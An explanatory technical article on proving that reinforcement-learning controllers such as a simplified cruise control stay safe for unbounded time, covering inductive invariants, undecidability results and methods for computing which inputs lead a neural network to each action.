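# Proving that reinforcement learning agents stay safe for unbounded time

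## A trained agent, a model of its environment, and safety for all time

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network maps each observation to an action. Researchers apply the technique to physical tasks, including robot control and driving, where the agent must also avoid certain states, such as collisions.

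Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that an agent stays safe for all time. Testing alone cannot establish this, because nobody can try every input and tiny changes to an input can make a network produce a wrong output (Bacci, 2021, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*). Agents also train in episodes of limited length. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, capped training episodes for adaptive cruise control at 1,000 steps. At ten steps a second, that is 100 seconds of driving, while a car may follow another for hours. A longer simulation would also end, so it could not show that the agent stays safe indefinitely. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, add that sampling gives only a probability of safety, and that a 99.9% guarantee is too weak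 when millions of vehicles are on the road.

A proof of unbounded safety covers every permitted starting state and every later step. The proof is about a model of the environment, so that model has to be defined first.

### The closed loop

In the model of Bacci and colleagues, time runs in discrete steps and the state x is a list of real numbers, such as positions and speeds. Each state follows from the one before it and from the agent's action:

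    x_t = f(x_{t−1}, a_t) + c_t

The update function f describes the physics. The term c_t is a disturbance, a push from outside that may take any value in a fixed set. The agent does not see the state itself. It receives an observation

    y_t = g(x_t) + e_t

where g picks out the measurable quantities and e_t is a sensor error, again from a fixed set. The network takes the observation y_{t−1} and computes one number for each available action, and the agent takes the action whose output neuron has the highest value. That action enters the first equation as a_t, the equation yields a new state, the new state yields a new observation, and so on without end. The agent and the model running together in this way form the closed loop.

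Adaptive cruise control illustrates the notation. One car, which the paper calls ego, follows another, called lead, along a straight line. The lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s, and at every step the agent either brakes or accelerates the ego car by 1 m/s². The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of both cars, but the agent observes only the distance between them and its own speed.

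Safety is defined relative to a set of bad states, here those where the distance is zero or less. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of states and actions that starts in a permitted initial state and follows the equations. The reach set contains every state that lies on some trajectory, and the system is safe if that set contains no bad states. As Bacci and colleagues remark, an agent that always brakes is trivially safe. To rule this out, training rewards the agent for staying close.

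Much of the work on verifying neural networks addresses a narrower question about single decisions, which is whether the network can pick a forbidden action for any input in a region around some observation. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that tools for this step-wise question are the most mature in the field, partly because they need no model of the environment. But without such a model, they cannot detect harm that builds up over many steps. A policy may withstand small input errors at every step and still eventually drift into a bad state, since each action determines which states the agent meets next. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, likewise states that checking the network in isolation cannot establish that the controlled system remains safe over time.

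### One rule per action

Inside the loop, the network only selects actions, so a description of which action it selects in each state can replace its weights. An action's guard is the set of observations for which the network selects that action. Given the guards, the agent and the model form a single transition system with one rule for each action: if the observation lies in the guard of action a, the next state is f(x, a) plus a disturbance.

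Computer scientists had a theory of such systems long before anyone trained neural networks to drive. A hybrid automaton combines discrete switches with continuous quantities. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) describes its jumps as guarded commands, each pairing a condition with the change that may occur when the condition holds. An environment with switches of its own requires more rules. A bouncing ball, another of the benchmarks of Bacci and colleagues, obeys one equation in flight and another when it hits the ground, so every action needs a rule for each case.

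A simplified cruise control is small enough to work through by hand. Let d be the gap to the car in front in metres and v the closing speed in metres per second. The closing speed is positive when the gap is shrinking and is always a multiple of 0.1. A step lasts 0.1 seconds, so the new gap is d − 0.1v. Braking lowers v by 0.1 and accelerating raises it by 0.1. The gap starts anywhere from 40 to 45 m, and the closing speed starts at 8 m/s. There are no disturbances, and the agent sees d and v exactly.

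The network has two hidden units. Each computes a ReLU, the function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

    score for "accelerate" = ReLU(d − 5v − 1)
    score for "brake"      = ReLU(5v + 1 − d)

At most one of the two scores is above zero. The first wins when d is greater than 5v + 1 and the second when d is smaller; at equality both are zero, and the tie goes to "accelerate". The guards are the two sides of a straight line, and the whole closed loop comes down to this:

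    if d ≥ 5v + 1:   d' = d − 0.1v,   v' = v + 0.1     (accelerate)
    if d < 5v + 1:   d' = d − 0.1v,   v' = v − 0.1     (brake)

The primes mark values after the step. From a gap of 45 m, the car accelerates for four steps, to 8.4 m/s at 41.74 m. Then it brakes for 73 steps in a row, until it is closing at 1.1 m/s with 6.70 m left. After that it switches back and forth across the line d = 5v + 1, creeps forward and ends up hovering about a metre behind the other car. (Nobody would want to sit in it, but comfort is not the property under test.)

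Guards are more complicated in practice. A trained network with two layers of 64 units each, the size that Bacci and colleagues used for cruise control, can divide the space of observations into a great many pieces, and finding its guards takes a separate computation. Sensor error also blurs the guards. If the reading of the gap could be off by half a metre, then either rule might apply when the true gap is within half a metre of the line, and a proof would have to cover both.

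### Why an invariant settles every future step

One trajectory of the cruise control went well, but there are infinitely many starting gaps between 40 and 45 m, and infinitely many steps after each. An inductive invariant lets us handle all of them together. It is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no single step of the closed loop can leave. The system starts inside this set, and if it is inside at one step, it is inside at the next, so by induction it never leaves. If the set contains no bad state, the system therefore never reaches one. Lechner and colleagues state this as a theorem for controllers whose weights are random within fixed bounds (they call the set a safe positive invariant), and their proof is no longer than this argument. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (2019) uses the name "separating inductive invariant" for the same kind of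 object in computer programs.

Invariants are attractive because we only need to check a single step from an arbitrary state in the set, and the conclusion then holds for all steps.

The set of all states with a positive gap excludes every crash, but it is not an invariant for the cruise control. If the gap is half a metre and the closing speed is 8 m/s, the car correctly brakes, but one step later the gap is −0.3 m. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a similar case, a car already too fast for its brakes, to explain why checking only the next step is not enough. The set has to shrink until it also excludes states where the car has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

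What decides whether a state is lost is the stopping distance. A car that closes at v and brakes at every step covers 0.1v metres in the first step, 0.1(v − 0.1) in the second, and so on down to standstill relative to the car in front. The sum is v(v + 0.1)/2. Define the margin h as the part of the gap that would then be left over:

    h = d − v(v + 0.1)/2

At the start, h is at least 40 − 32.4 = 7.6 m. Braking leaves h unchanged because the formula already accounts for the distance the car travels while stopping. Accelerating lowers h by 0.2v + 0.01, which follows from substituting the new gap and speed into the formula.

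So only acceleration can do harm, and the network accelerates only where d is at least 5v + 1. In those states h is at least 1 + 4.95v − v²/2. Subtract the loss, and the margin after the step is at least

    0.99 + 4.75v − v²/2

which is positive for every speed from −0.2 to 9.7 m/s. As long as the speed stays in that range, a positive margin stays positive.

We still have to show that the speed stays there. The network accelerates at speed v only if the gap is at least 5v + 1 metres. If the gap never exceeds 45 m, the network never accelerates when v is above 8.8 m/s, so the speed never passes 8.9 m/s. The gap does not exceed 45 m because it grows only when v is negative. For v to become negative, the car must brake at v = 0, and the network does this only when the gap is under 1 m. At −0.1 m/s it brakes again only if the gap is under 0.5 m, and at −0.2 m/s it accelerates at any positive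 gap. The car therefore falls back at no more than 0.2 m/s, and only by centimetres before it closes in again.

The full invariant consists of the states with h above 0, v between −0.2 and 8.9, and d at most 45, with d also below 1 if v is −0.1 and below 0.51 if v is −0.2. It contains all initial states, and neither rule leads out of it. For any v that is a multiple of 0.1, the product v(v + 0.1) is zero or positive, so d is never smaller than h. Since the margin h is positive in every state of the invariant, the gap d is too, and the car never crashes, however long it drives.

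The invariant is larger than the reach set. For example, it includes states at 8.9 m/s, although the car never closes faster than 8.4 m/s from any permitted start. This slack is useful because an exact description of the reach set would have to track the back-and-forth near the line d = 5v + 1 for every starting gap, which is unnecessary for the proof.

By contrast, some agents have a flaw that takes a long time to cause a crash. Suppose the car has a third action, which keeps its speed constant, and the agent always picks it. The car starts 100 m behind the other and closes at 0.1 m/s, so the gap shrinks by one centimetre per step. After 1,000 steps, 90 m remain. One of the two reward functions that Bacci and colleagues used for cruise control gives one point per step without a crash, so this agent would collect the maximum in an episode of 1,000 steps. A safety proof with a finite horizon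 of 1,000 steps would also succeed. Finite horizons are common. For example, *Closing the Loop* (2026), a recent work on scalable verification, includes the number of steps T in its definition of the system. Yet the car hits the one in front at step 10,000, a little under 17 minutes after the start. No invariant could prove this agent safe, because a set that contains the gap of 100 m and that no step can leave must also contain 99.99 m, 99.98 m and so on down to zero.

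### Sound methods, complete methods, and a limit on both

The proof for the cruise control depended on someone thinking of h. A verification tool has to find or compute an invariant itself. For a realistic agent it cannot compute the reach set exactly, so it uses an overapproximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the overapproximation contains no bad states, neither does the reach set. A method is sound if the model is safe whenever the method returns "safe", and overapproximation is the standard way to achieve soundness.

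A controller without a certificate is not necessarily unsafe, as Kresse and colleagues point out. On its way from 45 m, the car was moving at 8.4 m/s at a gap of 41.74 m and at 1.1 m/s at a gap of 6.70 m. The smallest rectangle in gap and speed that contains both states also contains 8.4 m/s at 6.70 m. The stopping distance at that speed is 35.7 m, so a tool that kept only the rectangle would report a crash. The car never enters that state, so the report is a spurious counterexample, a violation that exists only in the overapproximation.

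Soundness is also relative to the model of the environment. The proof above assumes that the lead car drives at constant speed and that the brakes always work. If the lead car stops suddenly, the theorem is still true of the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe.

A method is complete if it always finds a proof when the system is safe. (Bacci uses the word slightly more strongly, for verifiers that always determine whether a network is safe.) Marzari and colleagues list several methods that are both sound and complete for a single decision of a network, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In general, no algorithm can be both sound and complete for the closed loop over unbounded time.

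It predates neural networks. Henzinger and colleagues looked for the border between hybrid automata whose reachability an algorithm can decide and those where none can. On the decidable side they found a class in which every quantity changes at a rate between fixed bounds, subject to two restrictions: the automaton never compares two quantities that have different bounds on their rates, and it resets a quantity to a new value whenever those bounds change. Drop either restriction and the problem becomes undecidable. A single stopwatch added to a system of ordinary clocks is enough. Cruise control falls outside the decidable class on both counts, since the network's guard compares the gap with the speed, and a car's speed does not reset when the driver moves from one pedal to the other. (This does not make any particular cruise control unprovable, as the example shows. It means that no general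 procedure comes with a promise to succeed.)

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that safety is undecidable even without complicated physics. Its environment only returns the network's output as the next state. The proof makes the network imitate a two-counter machine, a primitive computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters. The machine can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. The state of the loop holds three numbers, the current line and the two counters. The network has a small block of ReLU units for each instruction. The block changes these numbers if the current line is its own and otherwise passes them on unchanged, so one pass through the network carries out one instruction. If the states on the "stop" line count as bad, the closed loop reaches a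 bad state exactly when the machine stops, and no algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it ever stops.

The proof needs only a single initial state and networks with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs can grow with the machine. Safety is no easier to decide for an agent that picks from a finite list of actions. Each action can add fixed amounts to the line number and the counters, with one action for each effect that an instruction can have, and the network can give the highest score to the action that the current line requires.

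Schilling and Zimmermann also prove that an algorithm can eventually find the violation in any unsafe system whose environment switches between finitely many linear modes. The algorithm computes exactly which states are reachable after one step, two steps, and so on, and compares each set with the bad states. If the system is safe, this search never ends. No sound method can be complete for these systems. If a method could prove every safe system safe, running it alongside the search would always determine whether a system is safe, and that question is undecidable.

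A safe system always has an inductive invariant that avoids the bad states, namely its reach set, but that set can be hard to write down. Henzinger and colleagues note that even in their automata, where each step turns boxes into boxes, the reach set may be a union of infinitely many boxes. Tools therefore look for invariants of a convenient shape, often polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces. Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program that uses only linear arithmetic, whether a polyhedral invariant exists that rules out a given bad location. *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (2017) was an earlier attempt at this result, meant to justify four decades of work on heuristics, but its proof covers only programs with some nonlinear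 arithmetic.

The same 2017 paper also notes that, for most families of shapes, one can list all the candidates and test them one after another, which will eventually find a suitable invariant if the family contains one. This method is too slow to be practical, and it never stops if there is no such invariant. Practical methods instead use the system at hand to guide their guesses, and they leave some safe agents without a proof.

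## Computing the states in which a network chooses each action

The guards of the simplified cruise control followed directly from its two score formulas. In the trained agents of Bacci and colleagues, each score depends on all 128 hidden units, so finding the guard for an action a requires working backwards from the outputs in which a scores highest to the inputs that produce them. Most of the literature calls this set of inputs the preimage, a term from mathematics.

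A guard can be an explicit list of polytopes (bounded polyhedra) or a collection of boxes, each labelled with the actions the network might choose inside it. It can also be a set of equations and inequalities that describe the network and are solved only when a proof needs an answer. In all three cases, the guard for an action may include extra states, but it must include every state in which the network chooses that action.

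### Why a guard may be too large but never too small

If a computed guard for "accelerate" contains some states in which the network brakes, the model of the closed loop allows both actions in those states. The model still covers everything the real system can do, so the worst outcome is a spurious counterexample.

A guard that is too small can produce a false proof. Suppose a defect makes the cruise control accelerate at a closing speed of 8 m/s with 33 m left, and the computed guard misses this state. The stopping distance at 8 m/s is 32.4 m, which leaves a margin of 0.6 m, and one step of acceleration reduces the margin by 1.61 m. The car then cannot avoid a crash. But no rule in the model leads to this outcome, so a proof based on the model could still succeed. The defect might occupy a strip of states one centimetre wide, which makes it easy to miss.

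A safety proof therefore needs an overapproximation of every guard. Much of the work on preimages computes underapproximations instead, for purposes such as proving that a network gives the right answer on at least 90% of some region. These can be converted into an overapproximation of the guard of an action a by taking the whole region and removing the underapproximated guards of all the other actions. This works because a state in which another action certainly wins is not in a's guard. The conversion is valid only if every removed state has been proven to belong to another action, so it does not work with guards that come from sampling.

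### Fixing which units are active

A ReLU unit either passes on its input (active) or outputs zero (inactive). An activation pattern fixes one of these two states for every hidden unit, which makes the whole network a linear function of its input plus a constant. For each pattern, one piece of the guard for action a consists of the inputs for which every active unit has an input of at least zero, every inactive unit has an input of at most zero, and the score of action a is at least as high as every other score. These conditions are all linear inequalities, so they describe a polytope, which may be empty. The guard is the union of these polytopes over all activation patterns.

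In the cruise control, let s = d − 5v − 1 be the input of the first hidden unit. The input of the second is −s. There are four patterns:

- If the first unit is active and the second is not, then s is at least zero and the scores are s and 0. "Accelerate" wins everywhere in this piece.
- If only the second is active, the scores are 0 and −s, and "accelerate" wins only where s is exactly zero.
- Both units can be active, or both inactive, only where s is zero.

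The union is the half-plane d ≥ 5v + 1, as before.

With 128 units there are 2^128 patterns, or about 3.4 × 10^38, but nearly all of them are geometrically impossible if the network has few inputs. The cruise-control agents observe only two numbers, so their inputs form a plane. Each of the 64 units in the first layer switches along a straight line in this plane, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces. Within each piece, the second layer adds at most 64 lines, so there are at most 2,081² pieces in total, or about 4.3 million. For an agent of the same size that balances a pole on a cart and observes four numbers, the same calculation gives a limit of 4.6 × 10^11, so the number of inputs matters at least as much as the number of units.

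Matoba and Fleuret published an exact method of this kind in 2020 and applied it to VCAS, a benchmark of nine small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes each network as having four inputs, including the relative altitude and the climb rates of the two aircraft, a single hidden layer of 21 units, and nine outputs, one per advisory to the pilot. The guard of the first advisory consisted of 131 polytopes on average, and the exact method took about an hour and three quarters to find them.

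The main problem seems to be the search rather than the length of the list. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, also ran the exact method on a toy parking task, where a network with two inputs and two layers of ten units picks one of four parking lots. By the calculation above, such a network has at most 3,136 pieces, and the guards had 13 polytopes on average. Finding them still took 53 minutes per guard, presumably spent mostly on the search. The method could not handle any of the larger networks in their comparison, the smallest of which had two layers of 64 units.

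No clever search will remove this difficulty in general. Even asking whether a guard is empty is NP-complete, like many well-known search problems. Enumerating it exactly is #P-hard, a result from 2023 that Marzari and colleagues cite in their survey to explain the turn to approximations. #P is the class of counting problems, such as how many assignments of true and false satisfy a logical formula, and researchers believe these to be harder still. The connection is that a ReLU network can imitate a logical formula, so an exact description of the inputs that it maps to "true" would also yield the count. (The result concerns the worst case as networks grow. It does not prevent anyone from listing the guards of a particular small network.)

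### Bounding the scores over a box

One can also check whether the network chooses the same action throughout a box of inputs, rather than finding where it switches between actions. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time.

In the box with d between 30 and 40 m and v between 4 and 8 m/s, the input of the first unit, d − 5v − 1, ranges from −11 (at d = 30 and v = 8) to 19 (at d = 40 and v = 4). The input of the second unit ranges from −19 to 11. After the ReLUs, the score for "accelerate" is between 0 and 19, and the score for "brake" is between 0 and 11. The "accelerate" score minus the "brake" score therefore lies in [−11, 19]. Since this interval contains zero, the box is undecided.

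Suppose we shrink the box to d between 35 and 40 and v between 4 and 6. The input of the first unit then lies in [4, 19], and the second unit is always off. The difference also lies in [4, 19], so this one calculation shows that the agent accelerates in all of the box's infinitely many states.

Branch and bound automates the step from the large box to the small one. It computes bounds for a box, labels the box if the bounds determine the action, and otherwise splits it and repeats. If we halve both sides of the original box, the quarter we just examined gets the label "accelerate". The other three have differences in [−1, 14], [−6, 9] and [−11, 4], so they need further splitting. The splitting never ends by itself, because the line d = 5v + 1 runs diagonally through the original box and some small boxes will always straddle it. With 16 equal boxes, 6 are undecided, and with 64, 12 are. Each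 round halves the undecided area and doubles the number of undecided boxes. With four inputs, each round would multiply that number by about eight.

The procedure has to stop at some point, even if some boxes are still undecided. For a safety proof, each of these boxes goes into the guard of every action the network might choose there. In the example, the 12 small boxes along the line would belong to both guards, so the modeled agent could either brake or accelerate in them.

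Bacci describes a version of this algorithm that he and David Parker published in 2020. They append an action layer to the network. Its output is negative when the network chooses action a and positive when it chooses any other action. The agent always takes a in the box if the upper bound on this output is below zero, and never does if the lower bound is above zero. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in half and puts both halves back in the queue, until it reaches a set precision. It keeps every region because every region matters, whereas ordinary branch and bound searches for the lowest value of a function and discards regions that cannot contain it. Bacci and Parker used the resulting boxes for a different kind of guarantee, an upper bound on the probability that an agent with faulty actuators fails within a fixed number of steps.

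A well-known weakness of interval arithmetic is that it does not track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a network gives one action the score d and another the score d − 1. The first score is always higher by exactly 1. But for d between 30 and 40, interval arithmetic puts the scores in [30, 40] and [29, 39] and their difference in [−9, 11], which does not show which score is higher. Splitting the inputs into smaller boxes eventually helps, but it takes many of them.

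Bacci and Parker therefore used a linear relaxation, which they took from a verifier called Planet. If the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y satisfies

    y ≥ 0,    y ≥ x,    y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. Because they relate y to x, the computation for later layers can still use that dependence. But the triangle also contains points that are not on the graph. For the first unit of the cruise control on the large box, l is −11 and u is 19, so at x = 0 the triangle allows any output from 0 to about 7, while the true output is 0.

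Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, showed early on that bounds of this general kind can support a safety argument. They used the verification tools Reluplex and ReluVal to bound the outputs of collision-avoidance networks, then followed every way an encounter could unfold under the networks' advisories. For systems inspired by the ACAS X family, they could prove safety as long as the motion of the aircraft stayed within assumed limits.

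### Cutting along slanted lines

A linear relaxation can do more than decide whether a box is settled. Carried back to the input, it yields a slanted line that cuts off part of the box. On the large box of the cruise control, the relaxation of the two units gives

    ReLU(s)  ≤  19(s + 11)/30
    ReLU(−s) ≥  −s

and therefore

    score for "accelerate" − score for "brake"  ≤  19(s + 11)/30 + s

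The network can choose "accelerate" only where the right-hand side is at least zero, which means s ≥ −4.27, or d ≥ 5v − 3.27. The part of this half-plane within the box is an overapproximation of the guard, and computing it required no splitting. Lower bounds on the same difference show that the network always chooses "accelerate" where d ≥ 5v + 6.10 within the box. The true boundary, d = 5v + 1, lies between these two bounds.

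INVPROP, a 2023 method by Kotha, Brix and others, improves such bounds by using each one to calculate the next. We now know that s is at least −4.27 in every state where the network chooses "accelerate", and those are the only states we are interested in. So we can repeat the calculation with −4.27 in place of −11, which gives s ≥ −1.92. A third round gives −0.91, and further rounds approach the exact boundary. This takes a lot of computation in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the amount grows with the square of the number of layers if INVPROP refines the bounds of every layer.

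Their own tool, PREMAP, avoids this effort and relies on splitting. It computes a polytope for each part of the input region, picks the part where the polytope differs most in volume from the true guard, and cuts that part in two. It either halves the range of one input or cuts along the line where a chosen ReLU switches. In the cruise control, a single cut of the second kind at s = 0 makes both guards exact. Cuts of this kind partly enumerate the activation patterns, but only where the approximation is poor. PREMAP also adjusts the relaxation. The lower line under an undecided ReLU may have any slope between 0 and 1, and PREMAP tunes these slopes by gradient descent to make the polytopes as tight as possible. In the calculation above, a slope of 0 for the second unit would have given s ≥ −11, which excludes nothing. PREMAP uses sampling to estimate volumes, but only to decide where to cut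 and how to tune, so the guarantee that the polytopes contain the whole guard does not depend on the samples.

The table below shows the overapproximations that Zhang and colleagues measured for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. In Dubinsrejoin it makes two choices at once, each from four options. The excess is the estimated volume by which the approximation exceeds the true guard.

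| Task | Method | Polytopes | Excess | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | INVPROP | 196 | 12% | 225 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 8 | 24% | 6 s |
| LunarLander | INVPROP | 221 | 38% | 358 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 90 | 25% | 50 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | INVPROP | 205 | 88% | 361 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 13 | 23% | 9 s |

PREMAP is much faster on all three tasks, although its result on CartPole was looser because its target was an excess of 25%. On the small parking network, INVPROP was faster and tighter. On VCAS, PREMAP overapproximated the guard with a single polytope on average, in about one second and with an excess of 4%. For the third advisory, however, it needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds on one of the nine networks.

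An excess of 25% can also be easy to reach. If the network chooses an action in 80% of the input region, the whole region is already an overapproximation with 25% excess, without any analysis of the network. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with an image classifier and had to set stricter targets for it.

They did not test in a closed loop how much excess a safety proof can tolerate, but very loose guards fail. Suppose each action's guard is a box that keeps only the range of gaps and the range of speeds in which the action occurs. For gaps up to 45 m and closing speeds from −0.2 to 8.9 m/s, the cruise control accelerates at some gap for every speed up to 8.8 m/s, and it brakes at some gap for every speed from −0.1 m/s upwards. The two boxes overlap almost completely, so the model would allow the car to accelerate when the gap is 33 m and the closing speed is 8 m/s. Bacci and colleagues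 tried guards made of such ranges and could not prove any of their agents safe with them.

### What sampling can and cannot replace

Several recent methods give up proof to gain speed. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called RF-ProVe. It draws 20,000 random inputs, runs the network on each and trains a collection of decision trees to predict which inputs lead to the chosen action. Each path through a tree defines a box of inputs, and RF-ProVe collects the boxes in which every sampled input led to that action. It then tests each box with more samples and discards it if any of them leads to a different action.

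The number of samples per box follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the network takes the action in less than a fraction R of the box. The probability that n independent samples all show the action is then below Rⁿ. To push this probability down to δ, one needs

    n = ln δ / ln R

samples. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this comes to 1,379. A box that passes is correct in at least 99.5% of its volume, with a confidence of 99.9%.

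An older method from the same group, ε-ProVe (2024), also replaces proven bounds with sampled ones but uses a single tree of splits, which tends to produce far more boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues compared both methods with PREMAP and the exact method, and the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reprints the results as its benchmark for this kind of analysis. Coverage is the share of the true guard that the boxes or polytopes contain, and error is the share of their volume outside the guard.

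| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
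| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |

On VCAS, PREMAP is about 500 times faster than exact enumeration, but in this comparison it computes underapproximations, and its 15 polytopes leave out 9% of the guard. On CartPole and LunarLander, its polytopes leave out about a quarter, because the coverage target was only 75%. A safety proof could use these polytopes only after the conversion described earlier. The approximate methods differ most on Dubinsrejoin, where the target was 90%. PREMAP reached 78.7% with 1,002 polytopes after 656 seconds, ε-ProVe ran into memory problems at 85% with 4,929 boxes, and RF-ProVe reached 90% with 136 boxes in 66 seconds.

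The boxes from ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe omit part of the guard and include states outside it, so even the conversion fails. An error of 0.3% can matter because a closed loop visits states in a systematic order and may pass through the wrong 0.3% on every trajectory. The coverage guarantee also assumes that the true guard is a finite union of boxes whose sides are not too short, which rules out a guard with a slanted edge, such as d ≥ 5v + 1. The coverage figures in the table are estimates from 10,000 samples. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues recommend their method for applications that can relax soundness slightly. It seems well suited to debugging an agent or finding where to train it further, but a proof of unbounded safety needs a different method.

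*Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) avoids the inversion problem by changing the model. Its TRIO framework builds predictors from transformations that act on a distance from a centre. Inverting such a transformation only requires finding one number, the radius, so the preimages are exact and have simple shapes. The paper proves that TRIO models can approximate any continuous function, together with its preimages, as closely as desired. The method does not help with an agent already trained as an ordinary ReLU network; one would have to train a TRIO model in its place, much as with policies that have built-in cells.

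### Leaving the constraints unsolved

Every method described so far produces a description of the guard before the safety proof begins. Bacci and colleagues instead write the condition "the network chooses a" as a set of constraints and run an optimisation solver on them whenever a step of the proof depends on the guard.

The scores of the last layer are linear in the values of the layer before, so "a scores highest" is simply one inequality per competing action. Only the ReLUs are not linear. For a unit with input s and output r, introduce a variable q that may only be 0 or 1, and choose a constant M that is at least as large as any value that s can take, positive or negative. The unit then becomes

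    0 ≤ r − s ≤ M·q
    0 ≤ r ≤ M·(1 − q)

If q is 0, the first line forces r to equal s and the second requires r to be at least zero, which describes an active unit. If q is 1, the second line forces r to zero and the first then requires s to be zero or negative, which describes an inactive unit. This is called the big-M encoding. It is exact as long as M is large enough, but too small a value would exclude some of the network's real behaviour.

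For the cruise control, the guard of "accelerate" looks like this:

    s = d − 5v − 1
    0 ≤ r₁ − s ≤ M·q₁,    0 ≤ r₁ ≤ M·(1 − q₁)
    0 ≤ r₂ + s ≤ M·q₂,    0 ≤ r₂ ≤ M·(1 − q₂)
    r₂ ≤ r₁

At d = 35 and v = 5, s is 9, and r₁ = 9 and r₂ = 0 satisfy the constraints, so the state belongs to the guard for "accelerate". At d = 30 and v = 7, s is −6. Only r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 6 satisfy the middle two lines, and they violate the last line, so the network does not accelerate there. The last inequality and its counterpart for "brake" both allow ties, so states on the line d = 5v + 1 belong to both guards, which is a harmless overapproximation.

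The encoding grows in proportion to the network. A network with 128 hidden units needs 128 variables of type q and four inequalities per unit, however many pieces its guards have. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. MILP solvers can find the largest or smallest value of any linear expression over the guard. For example, the invariant for the cruise control relied on the network never accelerating at a closing speed above 8.8 m/s when the gap is at most 45 m. Adding d ≤ 45 to the constraints and maximizing v gives this limit.

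The hard part is now left to the solver, which has to choose an activation pattern by setting all the variables q. In the worst case, it has to try exponentially many patterns. In practice, it sets a few variables at a time, bounds what the rest could still achieve, and abandons the attempt once the bound shows that it cannot beat the best answer so far. It can find the largest v without listing the rest of the guard. But it starts again with each new query, and a proof over many steps requires a great many queries.

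## Combining extracted guards with the environment model

A solver that starts again with every query repeats much of its work. A two-stage method avoids this by describing each guard once and leaving the network out of the rest of the proof. First, a network verifier computes the guards from the network alone. Each guard then becomes the condition on one rule of the closed loop. The result is an ordinary transition system, so any tool that can search such systems for bad states can check it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes this pairing of network verifiers with existing reachability methods as typical of work on closed loops.

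*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gives several reasons for keeping the two stages separate. The first stage works with any architecture that has a verifier, and the second can handle actions that a linear model represents badly. The queries to the network are independent, so they can run in parallel. The guards also stay valid if the physics changes, for instance when an engineer varies the disturbance to find out how much the system can tolerate.

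Julian and Kochenderfer's first test was the mountain car, whose engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so it must rock back and forth to gain momentum. They divided its positions and speeds into 341,523 cells and used a verifier to find which actions the network could choose in each. This took 73 seconds with ReluVal and 16 hours with Reluplex. The second stage took a couple of seconds and proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state. They also tried replacing the verifier with 100 random samples per cell, which took 173 seconds but missed one action in one cell, an omission that can make a proof false.

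Bacci bounded the probability of failure in the same two stages, using a standard probabilistic model checker for the second. He limited the number of steps because he could not derive a probability from an invariant.

### Why one range per action is too coarse

Bacci and colleagues used the simplest version of the two-stage method, with guards made of one range per observation, as a baseline for unbounded safety, but could not prove any of their agents safe with it. Some runs were inconclusive because the overapproximation contained a bad state, and others ran out of time. The paper does not break the failures down further. The failures were due to the method, since the joint encoding described in the next section proved all 11 bouncing-ball agents safe, even with plain rectangles as sets of states.

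In the simplified cruise control, the boxes around the two guards overlap on 98% of the region with gaps up to 45 m and closing speeds from −0.2 to 8.9 m/s. Wherever they overlap, the model allows either action, and the car can accelerate at any speed up to 8.8 m/s. A more precise verifier would not fix this, because these are the smallest boxes that contain the guards.

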